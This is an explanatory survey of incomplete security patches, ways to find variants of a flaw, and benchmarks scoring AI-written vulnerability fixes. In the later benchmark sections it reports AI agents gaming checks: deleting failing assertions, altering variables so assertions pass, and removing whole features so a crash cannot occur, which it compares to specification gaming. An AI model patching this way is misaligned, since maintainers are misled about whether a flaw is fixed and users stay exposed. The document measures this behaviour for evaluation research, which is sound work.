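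The hacking group APT28 was already exploiting the Windows Shell flaw when Microsoft patched it in February. Researchers at Akamai, an internet services company, found a bypass, which Microsoft fixed in April. A specially made Control Panel item could still make Windows contact an attacker's server and reveal the user's NTLM hash, which is derived from the user's password and which Windows uses to prove the user's identity. CISA later added the bypass to its list of exploited flaws, so attackers had used both the original flaw and the bypass.

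The third case is a memory error in the program that administrators use to manage Zyxel's GS1900 network switches. Zyxel released a patch on 16 June 2026. In September, the security firm GreyNoise reported that an attacker had used the flaw against 996 switches in 48 countries. *Zyxel Switch Patch Missed Flaw Behind Wave of Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another firm, Binarly, then analysed an exploit that matched GreyNoise's description and confirmed that all ten firmware versions released as the June fix were still vulnerable to it. The patch had added a check that ran only after the program had copied data unsafely.

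Binarly says the June patch may have failed, or the attacker may have used a different flaw from the one Zyxel meant to fix. In the second case, CISA would have been wrong to link the attacks to the June CVE, and the June patch might not be an incomplete fix. Zyxel gave the surviving flaw a new CVE and released another fix on 22 October. If the attacker did use the June flaw, rerunning the exploit would have exposed the bad patch, which makes this a much simpler failure than Roundcube's, although Zyxel may not have had the exploit in June.

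### What went wrong in the Linux kernel

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, which appeared in November 2025 but was finished by August 2022, looks more systematically at why fixes fail. The researchers searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases, mainly for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", and found 26 cases in which developers had to correct a security fix in the Linux kernel. In 11 cases, the original fix had missed some of the code that needed it. In the other 15, it had not repaired the flaw properly or had added a new one. The researchers compared the patches in each case and described three common causes.

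**The symptom misled the developer.** One kernel flaw caused a crash by making the program follow a pointer that led nowhere. The original patch handled the bad pointer incorrectly. The later patch added locking, which stops different parts of the kernel from interfering with each other while they use the same data. Bad timing had apparently caused the crash, which a developer who looked only at the crash could easily miss. The AI agent working on mruby made the same kind of mistake when it added a guard to the virtual machine, although the wrong number was in the compiler.

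**The developers overlooked similar code.** In another case, the developers understood the flaw and corrected it in several of the kernel's file systems. They missed tmpfs, which keeps its files in memory, and had to fix the flaw there separately. To find the omission, a tester would have needed to know that tmpfs shared the flaw, because rerunning the original trigger on a repaired file system would not have revealed it.

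**The fix contained a new error.** A patch for the part of the kernel that lets programs wait for many events at once introduced new data structures but did not release all the resources they used, which created a new way to make the system stop working. In another case, the developers wrote the right check but put it where the program could skip it, much as in Binarly's account of the Zyxel patch.

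The categories are useful, but the evidence for them has limits. The researchers give examples of each cause but don't count how often it occurred. They also inferred the causes from the code, and a developer whose patch treats a symptom may have misunderstood the flaw, or may have understood it and wanted a quick repair. The search found only cases publicly labelled as incomplete or incorrect, so it probably underrepresents fixes that were corrected quietly.

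Most of the incomplete kernel fixes were discovered within 50 to 200 days. Developers corrected some on the same day, while one lasted 1,564 days, more than four years. That patch was supposed to clear two unused fields in a block of data, but a one-digit error in a name made it clear the same field twice, and the other continued to leak information. The researchers report that delays became shorter over the years and conclude that incomplete fixes had become easier to discover. That may be true, but the study ended in 2022 and could not include a 2021 fix whose flaw took four years to find, so recent delays would look short even if discovery had not become easier.

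Two of the flaws in Google's 2020 review fit these causes. One was in FreeType, a library that draws text. It read an image's width and height from a font file and shortened these numbers before using them to reserve memory. In 2014, its developers fixed an overflow by rejecting images that were too large, but the check used the shortened numbers. A huge image could therefore pass as a small one and overflow the reserved memory, and attackers exploited this in 2020. Stone notes that checking the original numbers in 2014 would have stopped both attacks. The developers had fixed the calculation described in the bug report but missed a closely related error a few lines earlier.

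The JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser mishandled loops that count up or down by a fixed step. It didn't allow for the counter becoming an invalid number, which could happen under certain conditions. The developers added a check for this, but they assumed that the step stayed the same throughout the loop. A program could change it partway through, so altering a couple of lines made the old exploit work again. The next patch was stricter and closed that gap, but it introduced another vulnerability.

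These failures don't show that the developers were careless. Stone points out that vendors' need to protect users quickly can conflict with their need to fix the flaw thoroughly. Childs, more harshly, told Hurley that companies would rather spend their engineers' time on the next version than on maintaining the current one. Both explanations seem plausible, but neither comes with data on how much time developers had or how they used it.

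### Why lists of blocked inputs fail

A list of blocked inputs (a blocklist) lets through any harmful input its author did not think of, so an attacker needs to find only one. This probably explains much of why flaws that developers often fix with blocklists stood out in Terra's count of broken fixes. A blocklist written from a single report also closely resembles hardcoding, even if its author meant to solve the whole problem.

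Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the security training company PentesterLab, regularly reads new patches to prepare lessons and sometimes finds a way around them. In a PentesterLab post (2026), he writes that the failed patches of the previous 12 months clustered around two kinds of flaw. One is path traversal, where developers often repeat the plexus-utils mistake about similarly named directories. The other is server-side request forgery, the kind of flaw found in Roundcube.

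Request forgery is hard to prevent because the text of a link does not determine where the request will go. A program may approve a link to a harmless server, which then redirects the request to a private address. Or it may approve a domain name that leads to a public address, but the name may lead to a private one by the time the program sends the request. Nyffenegger adds that web frameworks, the toolkits used to build sites, protect against many common flaws by default but not this one. Developers therefore write their own checks, and many of these look sensible but fail on a single unusual case. This is one practitioner's experience rather than a count, but it is consistent with Terra's figures and the Roundcube case.

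A bug report can lead a developer to write an even narrower blocklist. Vvveb, a website builder, had a filter meant to remove dangerous sequences from file paths. A researcher got past it by inserting a null byte, a character with the value zero, and reported the flaw as a problem with null bytes. The developer blocked null bytes, which stopped the reported attack. But the underlying flaw was that the filter did not recheck its output after removing something, so attackers could use many other characters instead. Nyffenegger thinks a precise description of the root cause would have led to a real fix.

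The better repairs tend to control what the program does instead of trying to recognise every bad input. The developers of Indico, a program for organising events, changed it to save the result when it looks up a domain name, so that it sends the request to the same address it checked. The programming language Go now has a feature that confines a program's file operations to a chosen directory, so developers no longer have to predict every way someone might write a path that leads outside it.

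## How variants are found

Testing a repair for gaps requires finding variants. Some methods start from the known trigger and change it, while others start from the patch or the faulty code. Where they start largely determines what kind of variants they find.

### Three kinds of variant

A nearby input follows the same path through the program as the known trigger but carries different data. In the plexus-utils gap, for example, an archive entry bound for "reports-old" goes through the same unpacking code as the entry in the original report, and only the name differs.

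A variant can also reach the same mistake by another path. In mruby, assigning to part of a string and assigning to part of an array use different routines in the virtual machine, but both fail because of the same wrong number in the compiler.

The same mistake may also occur elsewhere in the code, because programmers copy code or repeat an error. For example, Linux developers fixed a flaw in several file systems but missed it in tmpfs, whose code their fix did not change.

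In Stone's terms, a patch is not correct if it misses a nearby input or another path, and not comprehensive if it misses the same mistake elsewhere. The three kinds are hard to separate in practice, because changing one byte of an input can send a program down a different branch, and two copies of a faulty function could count as one mistake or two.

### Expert review of the patch

An expert reviewer works out the root cause of a flaw, then looks for ways to reach it that the patch does not cover. In February 2020, Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero discovered that attackers had exploited the Chrome loop flaw, then realised that Chrome's developers had patched it three months earlier. Glazunov looked more closely at the patch and saw that it left a gap when the loop's step changes. According to Stone, the line of code that triggers the original flaw has no visible effect, so a tool that waits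 for a crash would have missed it. Glazunov could find the gap because the wrong assumption was visible in the patch.

Stone found the remaining flaw in Windows' printing component in much the same way. After the security firm Kaspersky reported that attackers were using the original flaw, Stone began to analyse its root cause and look for variants.

Experts can also find the same mistake elsewhere, but sometimes attackers find it first. In August and September 2019, two researchers separately reported flaws in the code that Chrome uses on Android to play copy-protected media. In both cases, setting up a component twice could leave the program with a reference to memory it had already freed. The bug tracker contains two comments that this code needed a closer look. In April 2020, Chrome's developers received a report of essentially the same mistake in a neighbouring component, and attackers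 were already exploiting it.

Expert review can therefore find all three kinds of variant, but it requires someone who has the time and knows the code. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes for a person to review one patch, which doesn't include building an input that bypasses it. The success rate of review is also hard to estimate, because Stone describes patches in which reviewers found gaps but doesn't count the ones they reviewed and found sound.

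### Searching for the same pattern

The Linux kernel study, *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, partly automated the search for repeated mistakes. It assumed that when a patch makes the same change in many similar files, the developers may have missed another file like them. The researchers split the fixes for 1,615 kernel CVEs into 2,753 patches, one for each changed file. A program called FixMiner compared the structure of the changes, ignoring details such as variable names, and sorted them into 311 patterns. When one fix repeated a pattern across many files, the researchers searched by hand for similar code that lacked the change.

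They found two cases that nobody had reported as incomplete fixes. One was in drivers for digital television hardware, where a control message can hold at most six bytes but an old check allowed 15. The developers had corrected the limit in several drivers, but others still had no length check. Maintainers later added the missing checks in an ordinary bug fix, without requesting a new CVE.

The other case was a 2017 fix to the way the kernel assigns memory to programs. Developers made the same change for a dozen processor architectures, but the code for another, NDS32, did not have it. The researchers count this as an incomplete fix, which is debatable. NDS32 joined the kernel only in 2018, when its developers reused older code without the correction, so the 2017 fix may well have covered all the code that existed at the time. This case is therefore more like the WebKit flaw that a later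 change reopened.

Two finds among 1,615 CVEs are weak evidence of how common incomplete fixes are, because the search can detect only one of the causes the researchers identified. They saw no clear pattern to search for when a developer had treated a symptom or put a check in the wrong place. The method also has no group of similar files to compare when a fix changed only one file.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, used language models to search more widely. They recovered 2,710 fixing commits from 19,325 high-severity CVEs and derived 1,033 rules from those commits. Each rule names a risky operation and describes what faulty and repaired code look like. A conventional program lists every place where the operation occurs and discards the clearly harmless ones. A language model then checks each remaining place against the rule, and a later stage tries to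 trigger a failure there.

Across 14 programs, the models flagged 2,933 places. The later stage had examined 2,125 of them by the time of the paper. It rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable, supported 382 with an argument but no observed failure, and supported 644 with evidence from a running program. So about half of the examined places were false alarms, even though a model had already read the surrounding code. Most of these finds are variants only in a loose sense, because the rule usually came from a flaw in some other program. They show how often programmers repeat known errors rather than how often fixes are incomplete. An earlier search that Wu and colleagues cite stayed within the Linux kernel. It used 135 rules to flag 22,568 possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed 246 of the 400 they checked.

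Rule-based search can miss many vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, an image library, that contained 21 vulnerabilities made public later. Only five reached the language model. The search missed eight because no rule covered their type of weakness, and earlier stages missed eight more for different reasons. Over ten runs, the model flagged four of the five at least once, but a typical run caught only one. Repeating the search can make up for the model's inconsistency, but it can't find vulnerabilities that no rule covers.

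### Fuzzing from a known trigger

Fuzzing usually starts from ordinary inputs, but a tester who wants variants can start from the trigger. The widely used fuzzer AFL++ has a mode for this called crash exploration. It makes random changes to the trigger, runs the program on each result, and saves the inputs that still crash it. Because the fuzzer favours inputs that exercise new code, it tends to find other paths to the flaw. This fuzzing is undirected, meaning that the tester doesn't specify which path to look for.

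Wang and colleagues ran this mode for 12 hours on each of 178 flaws. They cite earlier research in which variants of one trigger tended to reach the same bug by different paths, but warn that some variants reach a different bug. Shen and colleagues also used fuzzing to make the extra crashing inputs for their benchmark.

Fuzzed variants miss some weak patches. Wang and colleagues had experienced graduate students assess 305 AI-written patches that had withstood every variant, with three people judging each patch. By majority vote, they classed 57 as treating only the symptom. Twelve hours of fuzzing had therefore failed to distinguish these patches from the ones that corrected the root cause. Some of the 57 may have no bypass, since a patch at the crash site might happen to block every route to the bug.

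*Evocatio* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2022) examines inputs similar to one that triggers a flaw to find out how much harm the flaw could do, because a single trigger may show only its mildest form. For example, one file might make a program read one byte too many, while slightly changing a number in that file makes the same code overwrite a large block of memory.

Their tool first changes the trigger one byte at a time, trying every possible value, to find which bytes change the program's path and which change the failure. It then concentrates on bytes that change the failure and avoids those known to change the path. A modified sanitizer records the type of error, the number of bytes involved and their position in memory. Ordinary sanitizers stop at the first error, but this one lets the program continue so it can measure all the damage. The tool saves an input only if it fails in a new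 way.

Jiang and colleagues tried the tool on 38 flaws in eight programs, for eight hours each. It found about ten times as many distinct failures as AFL++'s crash exploration. It also found a new type of error for about half of the flaws (19 according to the paper's abstract, 18 according to its later discussion). Ten flaws that had seemed to allow only reading memory also allowed writing to it, which is usually more dangerous.

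One of these was in libtiff, an image library, where a function miscounted the sections of an image and the program then reserved too little memory. In two minutes, the tool found a one-byte change to the file that made the program use the wrong count in a different place, turning the illegal read into an illegal write. The change also sent the program into different branches, so the tool's inputs do not always stay on exactly the same path.

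Jiang and colleagues also tested old patches with the new inputs. For 16 of the flaws, they could identify a single commit that was supposed to fix the flaw and changed nothing else. None of the 16 patched programs crashed on its original trigger, but seven crashed on the new inputs. Inputs from AFL++'s crash exploration crashed only one program, which was among those seven. Newer versions had already fixed these crashes in every program that still had maintainers.

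Seven out of 16 is far above the 2.6% to 7% of fixes that studies of public records suggest are incomplete, surely in part because those studies miss unnoticed gaps. But the sample is small and consists of memory errors in programs that fuzzing researchers often use. Jiang and colleagues also counted a patch as broken whenever one of the inputs crashed the patched program, so some of the crashes may have come from other flaws. They were still checking most of the cases when they published.

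The method misses failures that need a longer or shorter input, because it keeps the input's length constant. Adding or removing a byte would invalidate its record of which bytes matter. It also can't explore some common memory errors, such as dereferencing a null pointer or freeing the same memory twice.

Directed fuzzing steers the search towards a chosen path or place in the code. *Facilitating Vulnerability Assessment through PoC Migration* (2021) describes a tool for testing whether other versions of a program share a known flaw. The old trigger may fail on another version just because the surrounding code has changed, so the tool records the path that the trigger takes in a version where it works, then alters the trigger until the other version follows a similar path. In a test with 30 CVEs and 470 software versions, it raised no false alarms, had a false negative rate of 7.9%, and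 identified 330 vulnerable versions that were missing from the public records. The tool is good at showing that a flaw is still present when its old trigger no longer works, but a search that follows a recorded path is unlikely to discover a very different one.

### Language-model agents

An agent can read a patch as an expert would and also run the program to test its ideas. Project Zero and Google DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep to do both. Project Zero (2024) argued that looking for variants suits language models better than an open-ended search for flaws, because a known bug gives them a concrete place to start.

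In its first large trial, the team collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine. It gave the agent the developers' description of each change and the changed code, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. Starting from one of these changes, the agent tried to adapt the developers' own test, found that its copy of SQLite lacked a component the test needed, and looked for a substitute. It then triggered a different bug from the one it was looking for. SQLite normally refers to a column by a number from zero upwards but uses −1 for a special row identifier. One function did not handle the −1 and wrote outside its memory. The developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report in October 2024, before it had reached an official release.

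The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. Fuzzers usually measure progress by how much new code an input runs, and that measure gave little guidance here. Project Zero acknowledged that the fuzzer was poorly suited to a text-based language like SQL, and thought that a fuzzer built for the specific program would probably be at least as effective as the agent. That opinion is two years old and is about an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it is little evidence of what current models can do.

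The team also described the flaw as "only loosely related" to the change the agent had started from. Finding it helps SQLite's users, who need every flaw fixed, but someone testing whether that change was complete would have to exclude the flaw because it involves a different mistake.

The same problem affects a more recent result. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, an agent that writes triggers for flaws whose location is already known. It is given the code from before the fix and the place where the program crashed, but not the original trigger or the developers' patch. Conventional analysis tools first trace how an input could reach that place. After each failed attempt, the agent is told which parts of the code its input ran, and it tries again. With the better of two models, it produced working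 triggers for 130 of 203 flaws in ten open-source projects.

Desai and colleagues then ran the agent's inputs on the patched versions, and 32 of them still caused a crash. They suggest that either the patch was incomplete or the input reached a separate flaw that the patch was never meant to fix. After reading the agent's logs, they mainly favour the second explanation. Because the feedback rewards an input for running more code on the way to its target, the agent sometimes reached unrelated code and crashed the program there. They don't say how many of the 32 inputs fall under each explanation, so the figure can't be used as a count of incomplete fixes.

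An agent can also start from the repaired program. Iranmanesh and colleagues use an agent to attack each patch after it passes the usual checks. The agent's bypasses may use different data, a different encoding or a different entry point into the program.

### What a set of held-out triggers can represent

Anyone making a set of held-out triggers must choose one or more of these methods, and the choice limits what the set can test. The table gives each method's likely reach, based on how it works and the cases above.

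| Method | Nearby input on the same path | Another path to the same mistake | Same mistake elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer looks beyond the patch |
| Pattern search | Rarely | Rarely | Mainly this |
| Undirected fuzzing from a trigger | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Evocatio's fuzzing | Mainly this | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Fuzzing along a recorded path | Mainly this | Rarely | Rarely |
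| Agent that starts from a patch | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it may drift to unrelated flaws |

A set of triggers made only by fuzzing would probably have missed the omission of tmpfs. Random changes to a file or message can change how a program handles it, but they are unlikely to switch the test to a different file system. A fixer could therefore pass every trigger in the set and leave the same mistake in another source file.

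The number of triggers can also overstate how well they test a fix. Jiang and colleagues started with one trigger for a flaw in sudo, a program that lets users run commands with an administrator's rights. That trigger wrote one byte too far, and within ten minutes the tool had turned it into more than 200 others, which wrote up to 120 bytes too far. The new triggers help in judging how serious the flaw is, but one correct check on the length would probably stop them all. Ten triggers that take different paths could reveal more about a fix.

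Most of the fuzzing methods also recognise a failure only by a crash or a sanitizer report. When a program extracts an archived file outside the target directory, neither occurs, because the program otherwise runs normally. Wu and colleagues point out that a test for such a flaw has to define the forbidden result in advance. The plexus-utils developers did this in 2025 with tests that check for files outside the target directory. Fuzzers can use such a rule, but somebody has to write one for each type of flaw, so sets that rely on crashes alone will consist largely of memory errors.

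Some held-out triggers test for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Suppose a fixer properly repairs the television driver named in a report, and one of these triggers then succeeds against another driver. The failure shows that the fixer did not search for other copies of the mistake, but it does not show that the repair was faulty. A score that combines these triggers with triggers for the reported copy cannot distinguish a fixer who misunderstood the flaw from one who understood it but fixed only the reported file.

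## AI-written fixes scored on withheld crashing inputs

Testers who have extra triggers for a flaw can use them to score a fixer who has seen only one. Shen and colleagues, who described the mruby case, did this with AI agents in September 2026. Their benchmark, PatchBench, gives agents 213 flaws to fix in 32 programs written in C or C++. On average, the agents stopped the original trigger in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45.3%. Two other groups, one using developers' new tests and the other using expert reviewers, also found that many fixes that pass the usual checks are wrong.

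### Choosing flaws whose cause is away from the crash

Shen and colleagues first tried an older benchmark, SEC-bench, which accepts a fix if one known trigger stops working. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the benchmark's 300 tasks using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. But 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack in the sanitizer's report. On the 92 tasks where developers had fixed the flaw outside the crash stack, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on it and passed. Some of those patches may be sound, since a flaw can have more than one good fix. Still, an agent could do well on SEC-bench without looking far beyond the crash.

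For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues therefore chose flaws for which the crash stack is a poor guide. They started from a public collection of reproducible flaws and used the functions changed by each developer fix to estimate where the root cause was. They then ran the trigger and recorded which functions were in progress when the program first reached a changed function and again when it crashed. They kept a flaw only if none of the changed functions was on the crash stack and no more than half of the distinct functions across the two lists appeared on both. The mruby flaw fits this pattern because the compiler had finished before the virtual machine crashed.

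Developers' fixes were not always reliable. For an overflow in the graphics library Skia, the collection listed a commit that only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted. The old trigger stopped working because its bytes now meant something different, but the overflow remained. Shen and colleagues dropped such tasks. For the rest, they made a reference fix by removing unrelated changes from the developers' fix. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the nearby code, so that an agent could not repeat a fix from its training data.

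PatchBench is harder than an ordinary sample of flaws because it excludes those whose fix changed a function on the crash stack. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 60% of fixes changed such a function. PatchBench's results show how well agents fix flaws whose cause is hard to find, and they probably overstate how often AI-written fixes fail in general.

### Making the withheld inputs

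Each agent received the program's source code, one trigger, the sanitizer's report, and commands for building the program and rerunning the trigger. The instructions were to fix the root cause and keep the program working correctly, but the only check they included was to rebuild the program and see whether the trigger still caused an error. Agents could not search the web, and most could spend up to $5 per task.

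Shen and colleagues made the withheld inputs with two ten-minute fuzzing runs per flaw. In the first, a directed fuzzer followed the original trigger's path through the program up to a chosen branch, then left it. In the second, an undirected fuzzer explored more widely. The directed run produced a median of 33 new triggers per flaw, and the undirected run produced 4.

The directed run was clearly better at producing triggers, but it did not necessarily test the fixes eight times as thoroughly. Many of its triggers may follow nearly the same code path, in which case one guard could stop them all. Shen and colleagues do not report how many bad fixes each run exposed.

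They then ran every input on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the reference fix. An input counted as a trigger only if it caused the reported crash in the vulnerable program but not in the repaired one. This removes most inputs that reach unrelated flaws, which made the 32 crashes in Desai and colleagues' study hard to interpret. Inputs that caused no memory error in either program served as the harmless inputs, which test whether a fix has damaged the program's normal behaviour.

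To solve a task, an agent's fix had to stop every trigger and pass three behaviour checks:

- The harmless inputs must not cause memory errors.
- The program must produce the same results from them as the reference version, such as the same decoded values or output files.
- The program must pass every one of the project's own tests that the reference version passes.

Because some programs give slightly different results each time they run, Shen and colleagues ran the reference version three times and discarded any input whose result varied.

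### Results for 11 agents

An agent here is a model combined with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. Shen and colleagues tested Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and several models in the open-source agent OpenHands. They also tested Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, the three top-scoring systems from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

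| Agent | Stopped the original trigger | Stopped every trigger | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
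| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

A benchmark that reran only the original trigger would have reported an average success rate 1.83 times the rate under PatchBench's standard. It would also have shown little difference between the better agents. Four of them stopped the original trigger in 96% to 98% of tasks, but they solved between 42.3% and 59.2%.

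The agents' ranking also changed with the measure. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth at stopping the original trigger, sixth at stopping all triggers, and eighth at solving tasks. OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped the original trigger far less often but solved slightly more tasks. The difference in tasks solved is only about four out of 213, so it could easily reverse in a repeat experiment. The 17-point spread among the four agents is much harder to attribute to chance.

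When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit to $25 per task, Codex's share of solved tasks rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all of that gain came within the first $15. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

The competition systems did worse than Codex even though Buttercup and RoboDuck ran the same model. RoboDuck prevented the original crash in fewer than half the tasks, so much of its shortfall was unrelated to the withheld inputs. Its software ended a run whenever it could not apply a patch, and it let the model give up. The PatchBench score therefore depends on both the quality of the surrounding software and the model's understanding of the flaw.

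### Surviving triggers and broken behaviour

In absolute numbers, Codex stopped the original trigger in 207 tasks, stopped every trigger in 174, and solved 126. So 81 of its fixes passed the usual check but failed PatchBench's. In 33 of these, at least one withheld trigger still worked. The other 48 stopped every trigger but failed a behaviour check.

The average across all 11 agents divides similarly. Fixes that failed to stop a withheld trigger account for about 17 of the 38 percentage points lost between the first and last columns, and fixes that broke the program's behaviour account for the other 21. Withheld triggers alone would therefore have caught fewer than half of the bad fixes that PatchBench caught. About a fifth of the fixes that stopped the original trigger failed to stop a withheld one.

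The agent's mruby patch from SEC-bench has both kinds of fault. It guarded only one of the routines that could read memory illegally, so a withheld crashing input that used another routine, such as the one that assigns to part of an array, would have exposed the gap.

On another kind of input, the patched program gives a wrong answer without crashing, so a search for crashes cannot reveal the problem. Comparing it with the original program would not reveal it either, because the original gives the same wrong answer. Only a comparison with a correctly repaired program shows the difference, which is why Shen and colleagues used the reference version as their standard. But ten minutes of fuzzing might not find either input, since both have to be valid Ruby programs with a particular number of arguments.

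Comparing results with the reference version caught failed fixes as well as side effects. Without this check, the average share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 points higher. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and concluded that none had fixed the flaw. These patches had stopped every fuzzed trigger and passed the project's tests, so their wrong results on harmless inputs were the only sign that something was still broken. A few wrong fixes passed this check too.

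The behaviour checks are also insufficient on their own. RoboDuck passed them in 51.6% of tasks but stopped the original trigger in only 46.5%, so in some tasks it passed them without a working fix. This can happen because a program that an agent has barely changed will usually handle harmless inputs as before.

### Four ways the fixes failed

Shen and colleagues looked for patterns in the fixes that stopped the original trigger and failed a later check.

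In the most common type of failed fix, the agent guarded the place where the program crashed. This type accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failed fixes, 47 of Claude Code's 87, and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the point where data overflowed it, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays, which still overflowed. The withheld crashing inputs did not expose every fix of this kind. Only 33 of Codex's failed fixes let any of these inputs crash the program, so at least eight of the 41 stopped them all and failed on behaviour instead.

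**The agent prevented the crash but left or caused wrong results.** In Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, a loop skipped faces with invalid numbers without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow, but the program then returned a different number of faces and arranged the model differently.

**The agent deleted the code that crashed.** In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, Buttercup stopped the unsafe copying by removing the whole section that extracts information about encrypted connections. Deleting code is sometimes right, for example when a program frees the same memory twice, but here it removed a feature.

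Some of the agents' fixes rejected the harmful input with a condition so broad that it also rejected valid inputs. Shen and colleagues saw this less often, because most of the agents' checks were too narrow.

The nDPI patch most closely resembles specification gaming because it passed the check the agent could run, although the instructions had asked for a program that still worked. The loop in Assimp looks more like an ordinary programming error. Both count as failures, and the scores provide no evidence about why the agent chose either fix.

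### PVBench and developers' new tests

Developers often add a test when they fix a flaw. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used these tests to score AI-written patches in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*. Their benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 flaws from 20 programs. They ran three repair systems, each with two models from 2025 (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), and gave each combination five attempts per flaw. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the trigger and passed the project's existing tests. Of these patches, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

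The new tests mostly reuse the original trigger but also specify what should happen instead of the crash. One flaw made the programming language PHP crash when generating the range of numbers from 9.9 down to "0", with the zero written as text, a mixture PHP allows. The developers' patch sent such ranges to the code that handles numbers, and their new test checks that PHP returns the ten expected values. An AI-written patch made PHP report an error unless both ends of the range were text. It stopped the crash and passed every older test, but it broke a legitimate use of the range function.

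That patch may well have closed the vulnerability completely, so extra crashing inputs might never have shown that the patch was wrong. The developers' test caught the error because it checked for the right answer. A few of the new tests also include another input. One for Python repeats the crashing call and adds a similar call with a different value.

Yu and colleagues compared all 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' versions. They found that 54% changed the right function but broke the program's rules, as the PHP patch did. Another 41% changed a different function than the developers had, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that the repair system had missed the root cause. The remaining 4% contained poor code, such as an overflow check that a compiler might remove.

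Their classification has no category for good patches that a test wrongly rejected, although such patches could exist. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that developers' tests may check a project's conventions and intended design as well as the root cause. Some tests in PVBench require an exact error message or return value. A patch that closed the vulnerability would still fail such a test if it rejected a malformed file with a differently worded message.

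The tests also missed some bad patches. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed and judged 74% of them equivalent to the developers' own. Most of the rest worked but were clumsy or slow. But 172 of the 1,702, about 10%, bypassed a safety check instead of fixing the problem. Some deleted the assertion that had failed, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. Others changed a variable just before the assertion to make the condition true. Counting these 172 as failures would raise the failure rate among the original 2,952 patches from 42% to 48%.

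Failures were concentrated in certain flaws. For 28% of the flaws, every patch that passed the usual checks failed the new tests, and for another 31%, every such patch passed them. A benchmark's average therefore depends heavily on which flaws its makers choose, as PatchBench's selection also suggests.

### Meta's AutoPatchBench

Meta's *Introducing AutoPatchBench* (2025) presented an earlier benchmark for repairing flaws found by fuzzing. Meta argued that general tests of coding agents did not address the particular difficulties of this task. In a passage of the announcement quoted by Hasnain, Meta reports that its model sometimes resorted to "cheating" by changing or removing code so that the crash could not happen, without fixing the cause. Buttercup did essentially the same thing to nDPI more than a year later.

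AutoPatchBench, which has 136 tasks from 46 projects, already had much of PatchBench's design. It tests each patch with further fuzzing and compares the patched program's behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. Shen and colleagues criticise it for getting its inputs from a single undirected fuzzing run, which they say rarely produces more triggers for the flaw in question. Their medians of 33 and 4 support this, at least for the number of triggers.

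It also compares the values inside particular functions, while PatchBench compares the program's final results. Two correct programs can reach the same result by different steps, so comparing intermediate values may reject a good fix. Comparing only final results avoids this problem but can miss a difference that doesn't affect the output for the chosen inputs.

### Expert review in the AI Cyber Challenge

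AIxCC assessed patches using both withheld triggers and human judgment. In the final, held in August 2025, seven automated systems searched for and repaired 63 flaws the organisers had placed in real open-source programs. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a 2026 review by Zhang, Park and colleagues, the organisers scored each patch against triggers from all the teams. A system could therefore lose points if a rival had found a variant it missed. *PatchIsland* reports that the organisers also read the patches after the competition, so a patch had to be correct as well as pass the automatic tests.

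Zhang and colleagues later ran two simpler tools on the same flaws, an August 2025 version of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a small agent taken from Atlantis. They gave each tool the real triggers and sanitizer reports. For 53 flaws, Claude Code produced a patch that built correctly, stopped the trigger and passed the project's tests. Two experts read these patches and found 20 (37.7%) wrong. For MultiRetrieval, 26 of 57 (45.6%) were wrong.

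The two best teams in the competition did better. Of the patches that counted towards their scores, 16% of Team Atlanta's and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shen and colleagues cite the review for a range of 16% to 38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 38% is Claude Code's failure rate among patches that had passed a fixed set of automatic checks. The 16% is 6 of the 37 patches that Team Atlanta submitted after screening them against many triggers and having another model judge them. The lower figure may show that screening works, but the teams also chose which patches to submit and did not all repair the same flaws.

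Another team, Shellphish, had all 11 of its counted patches accepted. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which may have helped. But the sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that cautious filtering and easier flaws both contributed to the perfect record.

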